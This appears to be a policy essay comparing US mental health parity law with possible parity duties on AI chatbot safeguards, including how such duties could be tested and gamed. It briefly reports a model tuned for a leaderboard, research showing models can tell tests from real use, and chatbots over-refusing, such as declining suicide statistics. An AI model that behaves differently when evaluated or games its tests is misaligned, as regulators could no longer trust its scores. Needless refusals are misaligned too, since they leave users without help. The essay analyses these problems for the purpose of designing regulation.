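Developers could also tune a model to a known test, as Meta did for commercial reasons in April 2025. It entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and released a different version to the public. Nobody has shown that a developer did this with a mental health test, although such tuning is one possible reason GPT-5.2 did so much better on some suicide tests than on others.

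A model may even behave differently during testing without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. They didn't test whether the models then behaved more safely, but a regulator should assume that some might. Using new, unpublished test conversations that resemble real ones would reduce both problems, and scoring several kinds of failure would make it harder to reduce one kind by increasing another.

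### Guidelines written by the insurer

A plan can also promise good coverage and then apply a narrow definition of the care patients need. United Behavioral Health (UBH), one of the largest managers of mental health benefits, did this with guidelines it wrote itself. Patients sued in 2014 in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*.

Their plans covered treatment only if it was consistent with generally accepted standards of care. Reviewers at UBH used the company's guidelines to decide whether a request met that condition. Under the 2014 guidelines, for example, reviewers could approve admission to any level of care only if "acute changes" in the patient's symptoms or circumstances ruled out a less intensive setting. A patient who was no longer in crisis but was likely to relapse could fail that test.

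In 2019, Judge Joseph Spero ruled that United Behavioral Health's guidelines were much more restrictive than accepted standards. He found that they focused on crises and neglected the underlying illness, and that they moved patients to cheaper care when it was safe, even if it was likely to be less effective. He also found that the company's financial interests had influenced the guidelines. In 2020 he ordered the company to reconsider about 67,000 claims from 50,000 patients, half of them children, according to The Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group that supported the patients in court.

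UBH appealed, and the same three judges issued three successive opinions. The last, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), reversed the order to reconsider the claims for two main reasons:

- The plans required treatment to meet accepted standards, but they didn't promise to cover all treatment that did. A plan could still exclude some of it.
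- The guidelines also contained many provisions that nobody had challenged. UBH might have refused some of the patients under those, and a fairer version of the disputed provisions wouldn't have helped them.

The patients had chosen not to prove that UBH owed any particular person money, because that would have meant examining each claim separately. This let them sue as a group, but they lost the most important remedy as a result. Because the claims weren't examined separately, nobody knows how many of the 67,000 refusals were wrong.

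The appeal court left much of the rest in place. It accepted that the challenged provisions did not accurately reflect accepted standards, and it kept the findings about UBH's financial motives that didn't depend on the misreading of the plans. UBH had not appealed the finding that it broke state laws on addiction treatment. In August 2025 Spero ruled that the patients could no longer claim UBH had failed to follow the plans' terms, but could still claim it had been disloyal and careless (Wille, 2025, *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*).

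The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Remedies Order* (2026), issued in February, calls UBH's misconduct "willful and systematic". It permanently bans UBH from using the old guidelines to apply the accepted-standards condition, and for five years any new criteria for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards. It doesn't require UBH to reconsider any claims. The order came almost 15 years after the earliest refusals in the case. In June the patients' lawyers asked for up to $33 million in fees and expenses, according to Law360's *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al*.

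The order also describes how UBH misled a regulator. Connecticut required insurers to use the American Society of Addiction Medicine's criteria for addiction treatment, or to show that their own were consistent with them. UBH claimed in documents it sent to the state in 2013 and 2015 that its guidelines covered three of the society's levels of residential care. They didn't, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that UBH knew this at the time. A regulator who checked only the documents would have had no reason to object.

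This is the clearest case of deliberate misconduct in the insurance record, but the judges didn't decide whether UBH had broken parity law. They ruled under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, which requires whoever runs a plan to act loyally and carefully for its members. A parity ruling would have required comparing UBH's guidelines with those for physical illness, and if both were equally harsh, they might have complied with the law.

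Several states have since stopped letting insurers choose the standard. California's 2020 law, sponsored by the Kennedy Forum, adopted the DSM's list of conditions and requires insurers to use guidelines from non-profit associations of clinical specialists. Like state fines, these laws generally don't apply to employers that pay claims themselves.

AI developers have the same opportunity, because they write the taxonomies that define which conversations count as dangerous. A company could improve its results by reclassifying conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails in 400 of 1,000 conversations about eating disorders, a rate of 40%. If the developer moves 300 of those failures into a category called "diet and fitness", the failure rate for eating disorders falls to 100 in 700, or about 14%, without any change to the chatbot.

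Developers do redraw their harm categories, though nobody has caught one doing so to escape a mental health duty, and so far there has been no parity obligation to evade. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the harms it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. The company may have had good reasons, and no law required it to keep the category, but the change shows how easily a developer can move a harm from one set of tests to another.

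Developers' focus on acute emergencies also resembles UBH's focus on crises. A taxonomy that covered anorexia only when a user was close to collapse would produce good scores but miss most of the illness. Regulators could prevent this by having clinicians outside the companies write the definitions, and by applying them to complete transcripts rather than conversations the developer has already sorted.

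### Therapists who exist only in the directory

A health plan can cover therapy generously and still leave patients without a therapist if its directory lists clinicians who have moved, have left the network or aren't taking patients. Critics call such a directory a *ghost network*. In *Inaccurate and Inadequate* (2023), the office of New York's attorney general reported on calls to nearly 400 mental health clinicians whom health plans listed as taking new patients. Callers couldn't get an appointment with 86% of them.

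Wrong directory listings can be expensive for patients. Susan Busch and Kelly Kyanko surveyed privately insured patients for a 2020 study in *Health Affairs*. Of those who had used a mental health directory, 53% had found errors. Patients who found errors were twice as likely to end up with a clinician outside their network as those who found none (40% versus 20%). The errors may not have caused the whole difference, because people who have to search longer are also more likely to notice mistakes.

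A directory can be inaccurate without the insurer intending to evade parity rules. Clinicians retire or change jobs without telling insurers, and directories of other doctors also contain many mistakes. But an insurer that knows its directory is wrong benefits from not correcting it, because its network looks larger than it is and it pays nothing for patients who give up looking for care.

A federal law that took effect in 2022 requires plans to check their directories at least every 90 days. If a patient relies on a wrong listing, the plan can't charge more than it would for an in-network clinician. Mercer's *Trump administration puts its stamp on mental health parity* (2026) reports that the Labor Department also made inaccurate directories an enforcement target in early 2026. Patients are also suing. In September, a federal judge let most of the claims against Blue Shield of California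 proceed. Law360's *Blue Shield Still Facing Therapy 'Ghost Network' Suit* reports that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of contract, but the judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Low pay and thin networks

Even an accurate directory may list few clinicians, and insurers influence how many through what they pay. Mark and Parish (2024), in *Behavioral Health Parity*, analysed insurance claims from more than 22 million people a year between 2019 and 2021. In 2021, patients went outside their network for 13.4% of office visits to mental health and addiction clinicians, compared with 3.8% of visits to other clinicians. The figure was 15.3% for psychiatrists and 1.7% for medical and surgical specialists.

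The difference in out-of-network use was far greater for some kinds of care. *Disparities in Use of Out-of-Network Mental Health and Substance Use Treatment* (Mark, Fujita and Parish, 2025) reported addiction and mental health treatment separately. In hospitals and similar facilities, 18.1% of addiction treatment was out of network, compared with 4.3% of mental health treatment and 1.5% of medical care. In residential care, the figures were 35.9%, 31.7% and 1.7%. These percentages cover only people who got treatment, so they leave out anyone who couldn't find a clinician and gave up.

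Mark and Parish compared pay for different kinds of work by expressing it as a percentage of the rate paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Plans paid mental health and addiction clinicians 102.5% of the Medicare rate on average and other clinicians 124.8%. Psychiatrists got 108.4%, less than the 128.7% paid to physician assistants, who are not doctors. Plans also paid some medical clinicians very well, presumably to get them to join. At the 95th percentile, medical clinicians got 279.9% and mental health and addiction clinicians got 164.2%.

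More recent figures come from the Mental Health Parity Index, which covers the four largest commercial insurers. The Kennedy Forum's *New insurer data reveals significant gaps to in-network mental health care* (2026) reports a pay gap of 16% to 59% across their networks. The index uses the contract rates that federal rules require insurers to publish. It compares rates for outpatient mental health and addiction care with those for outpatient physical care in the same network and area, again relative to Medicare.

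News reports say mental health clinicians earn 16% to 59% *less*, but the original announcement mentions only a "difference" without giving the base. The choice of base matters when gaps are large. If insurers pay 59% more for physical care, mental health clinicians get 37% less. The average gap that Mark and Parish found could likewise be described as 22% or 18%, depending on the base. TechTarget points out that the index also doesn't show what causes the gaps.

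Employers and insurers often blame a shortage of clinicians. Mark and Parish reject this explanation because the government lists more shortage areas for primary care physicians (8,544) than for mental health clinicians (6,822), yet patients went outside the network for only 2.2% of primary care visits. But the number of areas doesn't measure how severe each shortage is, and a therapist can often fill a practice with patients who pay cash, which few family doctors can do.

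Their figures for video and telephone appointments are more persuasive. Patients went out of network for 11.4% of remote mental health and addiction visits, compared with 2.4% of remote medical visits, even though remote clinicians don't have to live nearby. Massachusetts had the largest gap of any state for office visits. Patients there were 14 times as likely to go out of network for mental health care as for medical care, even though the state has more psychiatrists per person than almost any other. But Massachusetts is also rich, and many patients there can pay cash, so insurers may have to offer more to attract psychiatrists.

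The Mark and Parish study may be biased. According to RTI International's *New study finds continuing pervasive disparities in access to in-network mental health*, a subsidiary of a mental health foundation commissioned the study, and the national associations of psychiatrists and psychologists, whose members would benefit from higher pay, helped fund it. That is a reason to be careful with the study's recommendations, but the basic gap in pay also appears in the insurers' own published rates.

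Low pay is therefore partly within a plan's control, but neither study shows that insurers set it to avoid parity. They may simply pay what it takes to fill each network and accept emptier ones in mental health. The unenforced 2024 rule was meant to make plans address such gaps.

### A helpline number in place of help

A helpline number in a chatbot is the equivalent of a name in a directory. A developer under a parity obligation could write a banner with a helpline number for each of 16 conditions within days and report that every condition had a safeguard. The banners would help some people, but they wouldn't stop the chatbot from giving someone with bulimia a fasting plan in the next message.

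Chatbots already give helpline numbers when other help is needed, as they did in the tests of therapy exercises, but that looks like a side effect of training. It is only a prediction that companies would use the numbers to satisfy a parity obligation, but a plausible one, because they can cite the numbers in their defence, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

Some helpline numbers that chatbots give out are as useless as a ghost listing in an insurer's directory. A model trained on older web pages may still recommend the National Eating Disorders Association's helpline, which closed in 2023, unless its system prompt corrects it, as Claude's does. A regulator could easily find such errors by calling every number a chatbot gives out. It should also score how the chatbot responds after giving the number, since a user who doesn't call will probably keep typing.

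### Dropping coverage or leaving the law's reach

An employer that doesn't want to provide equal mental health coverage can usually provide none, but few have done so. GAO found that less than 1% of employers dropped mental health benefits, or health coverage altogether, after the 1996 Act. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's 2010 survey, 5% of the firms that changed their benefits because of the 2008 Act dropped mental health coverage. Those firms made up under 2% of all firms with more than 50 workers. Parity cost employers little, and workers would have noticed losing the coverage.

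Some employers and plans could also avoid the parity rules legally. The 1996 Act exempted employers with 50 or fewer workers, as well as any plan whose claims costs rose by at least 1% because of the Act. State and local governments that paid their workers' claims themselves could opt out, and some cities, counties and school districts did. Congress barred new opt-outs in December 2022 and let the existing ones expire. Workers whose employers opted out had no more protection than those whose employers broke the law.

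Dropping a topic altogether may be more attractive to AI developers than to insurers. An insurer that drops mental health coverage loses something its customers pay for, whereas a general-purpose chatbot earns little from conversations about bulimia in particular, and those conversations can lead to lawsuits. Developers would still find it hard to bar a topic completely, because users mention food, sleep and mood while asking about other things.

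Companies have already withdrawn topics and excluded groups of users, though not because of a parity obligation. In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. That November, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Both companies were under public pressure, and the restrictions may well have protected some teenagers. A parity obligation that did not take refusals into account would give other companies another reason to withdraw topics or exclude users.

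Regulation can also drive out a specialist product while general ones remain. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and the app Ash then became unavailable there. The Associated Press reported that people who downloaded it in the state saw a message saying the law had left general chatbots free to cause harm. Ash's maker, Slingshot, has an interest in that argument, but people who lose a specialist app can still turn to ChatGPT.

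A company might also redesign its product so that the law no longer applies. In Oregon, for example, an operator could remove the unprompted emotional questions that form part of the legal definition and keep everything else, including the users who confide in the chatbot. This is a prediction, since the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. A legislature could prevent it by basing the duty on how people use a chatbot, so that the law covers any product with many users in distress, whatever its features.

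## What parity laws changed for patients

The evidence that parity laws helped patients is good for what they were charged, mixed for the care they received and weak for their health. A law can make a plan's terms equal without getting patients more care, and more care doesn't guarantee better health. Health plans also found many ways around the rules, which could have left patients with no benefit.

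Americans were using more mental health care over time with or without parity, so a before-and-after comparison alone can't measure a law's effect. The better studies use a similar group that the law didn't cover and subtract that group's change from the change among people it did cover. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which nobody can check directly.

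### The fear of soaring costs

Insurers had long resisted parity because they expected patients to use far more care. The US government tested this on its own workforce in January 2001, when its employee health programme, which covered more than 8 million people, began to require equal deductibles, copayments and visit limits. *Behavioral health insurance parity for federal employees* (Goldman, Frank and colleagues, 2006) compared seven of the programme's plans with similar plans without parity, from 1999 to 2002.

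The share of members who used mental health or addiction care rose significantly in one of the seven plans and fell significantly in another, by less than 1% each. It didn't change significantly in the other five. Among people who used care, total spending fell by $69 to $202 per person in three plans and didn't change significantly in four. Patients' own payments fell significantly in five plans. Parity therefore shifted some spending from patients to insurers without increasing the total.

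*Evaluation of Parity in the Federal Employees Health Benefits (FEHB) Program* (2004), the full report from the US health department (HHS), says that every plan complied and none left the programme. It found no evidence that plans had achieved parity by worsening their medical coverage. But no plan extended parity to clinicians outside its network.

The government had also encouraged these plans to manage care, and many hired specialist companies to do it. Costs might have stayed flat only because reviewers were turning down requests for treatment. Oregon's 2007 law was a better test because it also barred insurers from managing mental health care more strictly than medical care.

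McConnell, Gast and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Health Insurance Parity*, compared 100,328 people in four Oregon plans with 19,634 people whose employers paid claims themselves and were therefore exempt. Average yearly spending per member on mental health and addiction care changed as follows:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans under the law | $196.60 | $268.59 | +$71.99 |
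| Exempt plans | $198.95 | $256.01 | +$57.06 |

After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, spending rose by an estimated $15.15 more under the law, with a 95% confidence interval from $1.58 less to $31.25 more. Even an extra $25 per member would have added only about 1% to the plans' total health spending.

The Oregon plans didn't tighten their reviews in response, at least on paper. One stopped requiring approval for outpatient care, and another began asking for a treatment plan after 30 visits instead of eight. McConnell's team recorded these policies but couldn't measure how strictly reviewers applied them.

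### Why charges changed more than care

A copayment is set in the insurance contract, so it changes as soon as the contract does. To get more care, patients must also seek it, find a therapist with a free appointment and have their plan approve the treatment.

Parity didn't lower what patients paid in every plan. In Oregon, compared with the exempt group, patients' yearly payments fell by about $32 in one plan and $17 in another, and barely changed in a third. They rose by $21 in the fourth, which had raised deductibles for all its coverage, as parity allows.

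Before Oregon's parity law, roughly 5% of patients went over their plan's visit limit because plans made exceptions. Abolishing the limits therefore gave fewer people extra visits than one might expect. If 5% of patients each gained ten visits a year, the average would rise by only half a visit, even though the extra visits could matter a great deal to those patients.

*Association of Federal Mental Health Parity Legislation With Health Care Use* (Haffajee, Mello and colleagues, 2019) found an average effect of about that size for the 2008 Act. The study matched 11,226 adults with a mental health disorder, whose employers came under the Act in 2010, with the same number from small employers that remained exempt. In the second year, the Act was associated with 0.59 more visits per person (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.81) and a $2.03 lower charge per visit (0.89 to 3.17). A $2 saving seems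 too small to explain the extra visits, so the end of visit limits probably mattered more.

*The Effects of Federal Parity on Mental Health Services Use and Spending* (2019) used a national survey of people with insurance through work and found no significant effect on use, spending or charges. It compared large employers with small ones, which were exempt from the parity law, using 66,602 yearly records from 2005 to 2013. The share of people who saw a mental health specialist rose by an estimated 0.46 percentage points, with an interval from -0.67 to 1.58. About 4% saw one in a typical year, so the interval includes an increase of more than a third. The two groups' trends on this measure had also differed before the law, which makes the estimate less reliable.

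These results are compatible because Haffajee and colleagues followed people who already had a disorder, while the survey included everyone. The survey study suggests that its effects were small either because most plans already had equal terms or because many were breaking the law. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with ASPE's finding that many plans still had stricter visit limits in 2010. Those limits soon disappeared, so any remaining violations probably involved non-numerical limits.

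Lower charges don't always bring in more patients. Between 2010 and 2014, Medicare cut patients' share of the bill for outpatient mental health care from 50% to 20%. *Assessment of Behavioral Health Services Use Among Low-Income Medicare Beneficiaries* compared low-income patients affected by the cut with others whose care was already free. Spending on care for the first group didn't rise relative to spending on the second.

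### Which patients gained

Patients who already used a lot of care generally gained the most. In the study by Haffajee and colleagues, the quarter of patients with the most visits beforehand gained 0.76 visits a year, or about 10%. Richard Frank, a co-author of the federal employee study, said the "big winners" on charges were the sickest patients, including those who needed hospital care, according to California Healthline's *Mental Health Parity Might Not Increase Spending*.

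Some families with children also saved money. After the 2008 Act, children in the plans it covered spent an average of $140 less on mental health care than the comparison group's trend predicted (95% confidence interval $84 to $196), MDedge, a medical news site, reported. Among federal employees' children, the savings were significant in three of seven plans, according to Psychiatric News' *Does Parity Deserve Credit for Drop in MH Costs?*

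One study, reported in Psychiatric News (2013), compared 19,094 of the federal employees with 10,521 people in private plans without parity and broke down the results by condition. Patients with bipolar disorder, major depression or adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event) paid less out of pocket, but none of the three groups used more care. The savings thus reached people with severe and milder conditions alike.

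Addiction treatment shows larger effects, but the evidence conflicts. Mulvaney-Day, Gibbons and Alikhan (2019) analysed claims from about 150 large employers up to September 2015. They found that the 2008 Act's effect on visits per patient was roughly ten times as large for addiction as for mental health, and was still growing when the study ended. The difference is plausible because some insurers may not have covered addiction at all before the Act. Much of the new spending went to clinicians outside the plans' networks. The study had no group of exempt patients, so it used other medical care as a benchmark, which makes it weaker evidence than the Oregon study.

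Visits per patient can rise without more people entering treatment. *Changes in Access to Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (Creedon, Horgan and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey of adults who needed addiction treatment. Among those with group insurance, mostly through an employer, the share who got treatment in a year was 6.4% before the Act and 7.0% afterwards, according to the abstract in InsuranceNewsNet's *Studies from Brandeis University Yield New Information about Mental Health Diseases* (2025). Relative to people who bought their own insurance, the share rose by 3.1 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 3.8 to a rise of 10, so the data fit both no effect and a doubling of the share treated.

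The same survey suggests why insurance rules have a limited effect on addiction treatment. Among people with group insurance who felt they needed treatment and hadn't received it, about 15% mentioned cost after the Act, while 67% were ambivalent about seeking help. Nearly 40% of all people with group insurance and an addiction didn't know whether their plan covered treatment.

State laws had clearer effects. Wen, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *State parity laws and access to treatment for substance use disorder*, studied laws that took effect between 2000 and 2008. Treatment rates rose by 9% across specialist facilities and by 15% in those that accept private insurance, according to *State Substance Use Disorder Parity Laws Can Increase Treatment Rate*.

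Some of that gain may have left other patients worse off. *The effect of state parity laws on how providers treat substance use*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes research in which treatment centres shifted towards private patients after a parity law and participated less in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Admissions rose significantly only after three or four years, and centres became more selective, possibly favouring patients who were easier to treat.

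The survey study of the 2008 Act cites research in which patients with eating disorders or autism used more services afterwards but didn't pay less. However, most early evaluations of the Act had no comparison group. Zivin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also lacked one in *Perinatal Psychotherapy Use and Costs Before and After Federally Mandated Health Insurance*. They found that psychotherapy use among women with mood and anxiety disorders around childbirth fell when the Act passed and then rose steadily, but other factors could have caused either change.

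An increase in care after a parity law takes effect may have another cause. *Medicare Parity and Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Costs Among Beneficiaries* found that patients with depression appeared to use more care after Medicare introduced parity. After accounting for new national guidelines on depression screening, the increase was associated with the guidelines and no longer with parity.

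### Whether patients got healthier

Few studies measured health directly. Haffajee and colleagues found no significant change in emergency visits or hospital stays, and HHS found that the quality of care for depression and addiction improved slightly or not at all.

Researchers have studied suicide more often, because every state records it. Klick and Markowitz (2006), in *Are mental health insurance mandates effective?*, found that state mental health insurance laws didn't reduce adult suicide between 1981 and 2000. But many of those laws only made insurers provide or offer some mental health coverage, without making it equal. Lang (2013), in *The Impact of Mental Health Insurance Laws on State Suicide Rates*, studied parity laws specifically and found that suicide rates fell by 5%. Keisha Solomon, an economist, found that between 1998 and 2008, suicide rates and reports of days in poor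 mental health both fell after states passed full parity laws.

Sharma (2022), in *Essays on Health Economics*, re-examined the question with data from 1990 to 2010, when 30 states had passed parity laws. Standard methods can go wrong when a law's effects differ between states that adopt it early and late, so Sharma also used newer methods that allow for this. Sharma found no significant effect on overall suicide rates with either approach. The standard estimate was a fall of about 1.8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 2%. That range includes zero effect and only just includes Lang's result.

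A 5% fall in a state's suicide rate would be surprisingly large. State parity laws don't apply to employers that pay claims themselves, to Medicare or to people without insurance. If a law improved coverage for a quarter of a state's residents, and they had the average suicide rate, suicides among them would have to fall by 20% to reduce the state's rate by 5%. Such a large drop is hard to believe because care increased only modestly, so any true effect is probably smaller.

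Sharma also found that violent crime fell by 5% to 7% after parity laws passed, which would be a large benefit to people other than patients. This is puzzling because the same dissertation found no improvement in young people's mental health and no growth in the number of treatment centres.

Reviews of the research are more favourable about access than about health. The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Mental Health and Mental Illness* covers 30 studies found up to March 2011 and recommends parity laws. It reports a median rise of 13.6 percentage points in access to care, but this figure comes from only three studies. It also says two studies linked such laws to lower suicide rates, but the two suicide studies it lists, one by Lang and one by Klick and Markowitz, disagree. *Evaluating the Impact of the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act*, a preprint reviewing research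 from 1997 to 2025, concludes that outpatient use improved after the 2008 Act but non-numerical limits on treatment, narrow networks and staff shortages still restricted access.

### What insurance results can predict about chatbots

All this evidence concerns paying for care, and no study has yet measured the effect of a parity duty on a chatbot. For chatbots, the closest equivalent to equal coverage terms would be equal scores on a regulator's test. A developer could achieve equal scores without treating real users any better, just as health plans equalised copayments without many more people getting care.

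However, a real improvement in safeguards should reach chatbot users more easily. An insured patient still has to find a therapist, whereas a better safeguard for mania can work in a manic user's next conversation. The effect of a safer answer on that user's health is unknown, partly because a user the chatbot refuses may look for the same advice elsewhere.

Parity was cheap for insurers, partly because few patients needed the extra coverage. That finding doesn't apply to stricter AI safeguards, because their main drawback would be over-refusal, which none of these studies measured.

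Researchers could also use difference-in-differences to evaluate chatbot laws, with the conditions a law omits as the comparison group. Suppose a model's failure rate on eating disorders, which the law names, falls from 40% to 25%, while its failure rate on bipolar disorder, which the law omits, falls from 50% to 42%. The law's estimated effect would be a reduction of seven percentage points (15 minus 8). If work on eating disorders also improved protection for bipolar disorder, the estimate would understate the law's effect. If the developer moved staff from bipolar disorder to eating disorders, the estimate would overstate the law's benefit, because part of the difference would come from neglect of bipolar disorder.

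## Forms that a duty on AI developers could take

A law against uneven safeguards doesn't have to demand equal failure rates. Legislators could choose from at least five designs:

- *Maximum gap*: a developer's failure rates in any two categories can differ by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. This is a parity obligation in its purest form. Nobody seems to have proposed it for chatbots.
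- *Minimum standard*: the failure rate in each category must stay below a ceiling. Common Sense Media leans this way, arguing that companies have concentrated on suicide while teenagers need support for every condition they experience.
- *Explain or repair*: a developer with a large gap must justify it or reduce it. The 2024 rule took roughly this approach to insurers. Schoene has made the same demand of AI companies informally, asking in an interview with Northeastern University, "Why are they not doing it?"
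- *Publication*: a developer must publish its results for each category but can decide for itself what to do about them. Ambrose favours transparency, together with targeted safeguards and parental controls.
- *Expected harm*: a developer must take reasonable steps to reduce the total harm from its failures, whichever category they fall in. The closest proposal is the legal duty of care in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy brief from a US advocacy group that wants binding duties instead of voluntary commitments.

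### Three invented models

The same chatbot can pass under one design and fail under another. The failure rates below are invented, and so are the numbers of conversations in which a failure could do harm.

| | Suicide | Self-harm | Substance use | Eating disorders | Largest gap | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 | | |
| Model A | 4% | 6% | 40% | 50% | 46 points | 370 |
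| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 500 |
| Model C | 2% | 5% | 15% | 18% | 16 points | 139 |

A rule limiting the gap between categories to ten points would pass only Model B, the worst of the three. Giving some harms more weight than others would not justify that result, because Model C has the lowest failure rate in every category and Model B does no better than Model A in any of them.

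Model A's developer could also comply by letting the model's failure rates for suicide and self-harm rise to 40%. Its largest gap would then be exactly ten points, but it would fail in 70 more conversations, all about suicide or self-harm.

Only Model C would meet a 20% ceiling on the failure rate in each category, which is the right result here. But Model C's developer could let the model's failure rate on suicide rise from 2% to 20% and still comply. The ceiling also doesn't limit total failures consistently. A model that failed 20% of the time in every category would comply despite 200 failures, while one that failed 1% of the time in three categories and 21% of the time on eating disorders would be in breach with only 90. A regulator could reduce these problems by setting a lower ceiling for suicide and forbidding developers to let a good safeguard get worse.

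A duty only to publish would permit all three models. The effect of a duty to explain or repair depends on what triggers it. If only a gap of more than ten points triggered it, Model B's developer would not have to explain anything. The duty therefore also needs to apply when a failure rate is high in itself, so somebody still has to decide what rate counts as high.

The expected-harm design uses a total. With *n*, *p* and *h* again standing for a category's conversations, failure rate and average harm per failure, it is

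*H* = Σ (*n* × *p* × *h*),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the categories. If every failure is equally harmful, *H* is proportional to the number of failures, and Model C is best, followed by Model A and then Model B.

### When widening a gap is right

Suppose Model A's developer has time for one project. It can cut the failure rate on suicide from 4% to 2%, which would prevent two failures, or cut the rate on eating disorders from 50% to 40%, which would prevent 40. The suicide project does more good only if a failure on suicide is more than 20 times as serious as one on eating disorders.

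That might be true. If a bad answer about suicide were 30 times as harmful on average, preventing two of them would do as much good as preventing 60 bad answers about eating disorders. The developer should then improve its suicide safeguards, even though this would widen its largest gap from 46 points to 48. A limit on the gap would push it to work on eating disorders instead. So would a 20% ceiling, because Model A already meets it on suicide and would get no credit for doing better.

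The figure of 20 depends on how quickly each project makes progress. If the eating disorder project cut the failure rate only from 50% to 49%, it would prevent four failures, and the suicide project would take priority if a suicide failure was more than twice as grave as an eating disorder failure. To justify a wide gap, a developer therefore needs evidence about severity and about how much its engineers could achieve elsewhere. Saying that suicide is worse isn't enough to justify leaving the failure rate on eating disorders at 50%.

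### Why the best formula is hard to enforce

Expected harm gives the most sensible answers in these examples, and American courts already use similar reasoning. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. If a $50,000 safeguard would prevent 40 failures, a developer applying this test should build it if the average failure would cause more than $1,250 of harm.

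But there is no agreed figure for the harm a bad answer about fasting does. A developer that chose its own severity weights could justify almost any set of priorities, and a regulator would have no firmer basis for choosing the weights.

Counting the conversations is also a problem. A developer with no classifier for mania will find few manic users in its logs, so *n* will look small and mania will seem unimportant. Regulators could use outside estimates of how common each condition is, but these wouldn't show how often people with that condition confide in a chatbot.

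A total can also hide failures that affect people with a rare condition. If Model C had ten more conversations with users who have bipolar disorder and failed in nine of them, its total would rise only from 139 to 148. A ceiling for each condition would catch these failures.

Expected harm is therefore more useful as a way to judge a developer's explanation than as a rule with a pass mark.

### Data, gaming and refusals

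The designs also differ in what they require of regulators and companies:

| Design | Data needed | Easiest way to game it | Burden on small developers | Effect on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap | Failure rates from equally difficult tests | Weaken the best safeguard | High, because a change in one category can cause a breach in another | Encourages refusals in the weakest categories |
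| Minimum standard | A test and a ceiling for each category | Train the model on the test | High for those far above the ceiling | Encourages refusals until the model passes |
| Explain or repair | Failure rates and internal records | Write a vague explanation | Moderate, mostly paperwork | Lets developers cite refusals as a reason for a gap |
| Publication | Failure rates for each category | Pick flattering tests or merge categories | Low | Encourages refusals if only failures are public |
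| Expected harm | Failure rates, user numbers and severity weights | Undercount the users at risk | Low in total, but the calculation is difficult | Can count refusals as harm |

A maximum gap needs the most precise data. Suppose a model's true failure rates are 10% for suicide and 20% for eating disorders, and a regulator runs 100 conversations on each. The measured gap could easily fall anywhere from zero to 20 points. A ceiling is easier to check when a model's failure rate is far above or below it, but close cases require many more conversations. If Model C failed 18% of its eating disorder tests, the regulator would need about 1,000 conversations to be confident that the true rate was under 20%.

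The ceiling on failure rates also has to suit the test. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half the scenarios in an open-source child safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, 2026) tested seven leading models on another child safety benchmark and found failure rates from 2% to 58%. A 20% ceiling would fail the average model on KORA's test and pass at least one model on *CAREBench*.

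MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets most of its pass marks by comparing models with each other. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades a chatbot on each hazard against a reference built from two of the safest small open models. A chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference. This largely corrects for unequal test difficulty, because the reference also gives more bad answers when the questions are harder.

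But grading against a reference also makes the industry's existing neglect part of the standard. If the reference failed in 40% of conversations about eating disorders, Model A's 50% failure rate would be graded "Good". Only the top grade has a fixed limit, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers be bad.

A ceiling can be so low that it amounts to a ban. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). Even Model C fails 5% of the time on self-harm, so its developer would probably have had to exclude children to comply.

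Requiring developers to publish safeguard results is the cheapest design, and outsiders already publish some. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Adam's Law requires large operators to post a "high-level summary" of each independent audit, but the full report stays confidential even if the Attorney General obtains it (CalMatters, 2026), so parents may never see separate results for suicide and eating disorders.

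Published scores can also lead companies to avoid difficult cases. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, surgeons shifted towards healthier patients and sicker patients did worse. A chatbot developer could similarly improve its published failure rates by refusing to talk to users who seem unwell.

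Needless refusals could change how the three invented models compare. Suppose each also has 10,000 harmless conversations, of which Model A refuses 2% and Model C refuses 30%. Model C then has 231 fewer failures than Model A but 2,800 more needless refusals. It is better overall only if one failure is more than about 12 times as bad as one needless refusal.

TribLive described a study in which Gemini was the chatbot least likely to answer any question about suicide, including requests for basic statistics. One of the researchers, Ateev Mehrotra, worried that cautious lawyers would tell developers to refuse anything containing the word "suicide".

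How a chatbot refuses also matters. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on therapy and crisis lines suggests that sudden endings can do harm, though Morrin accepts that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

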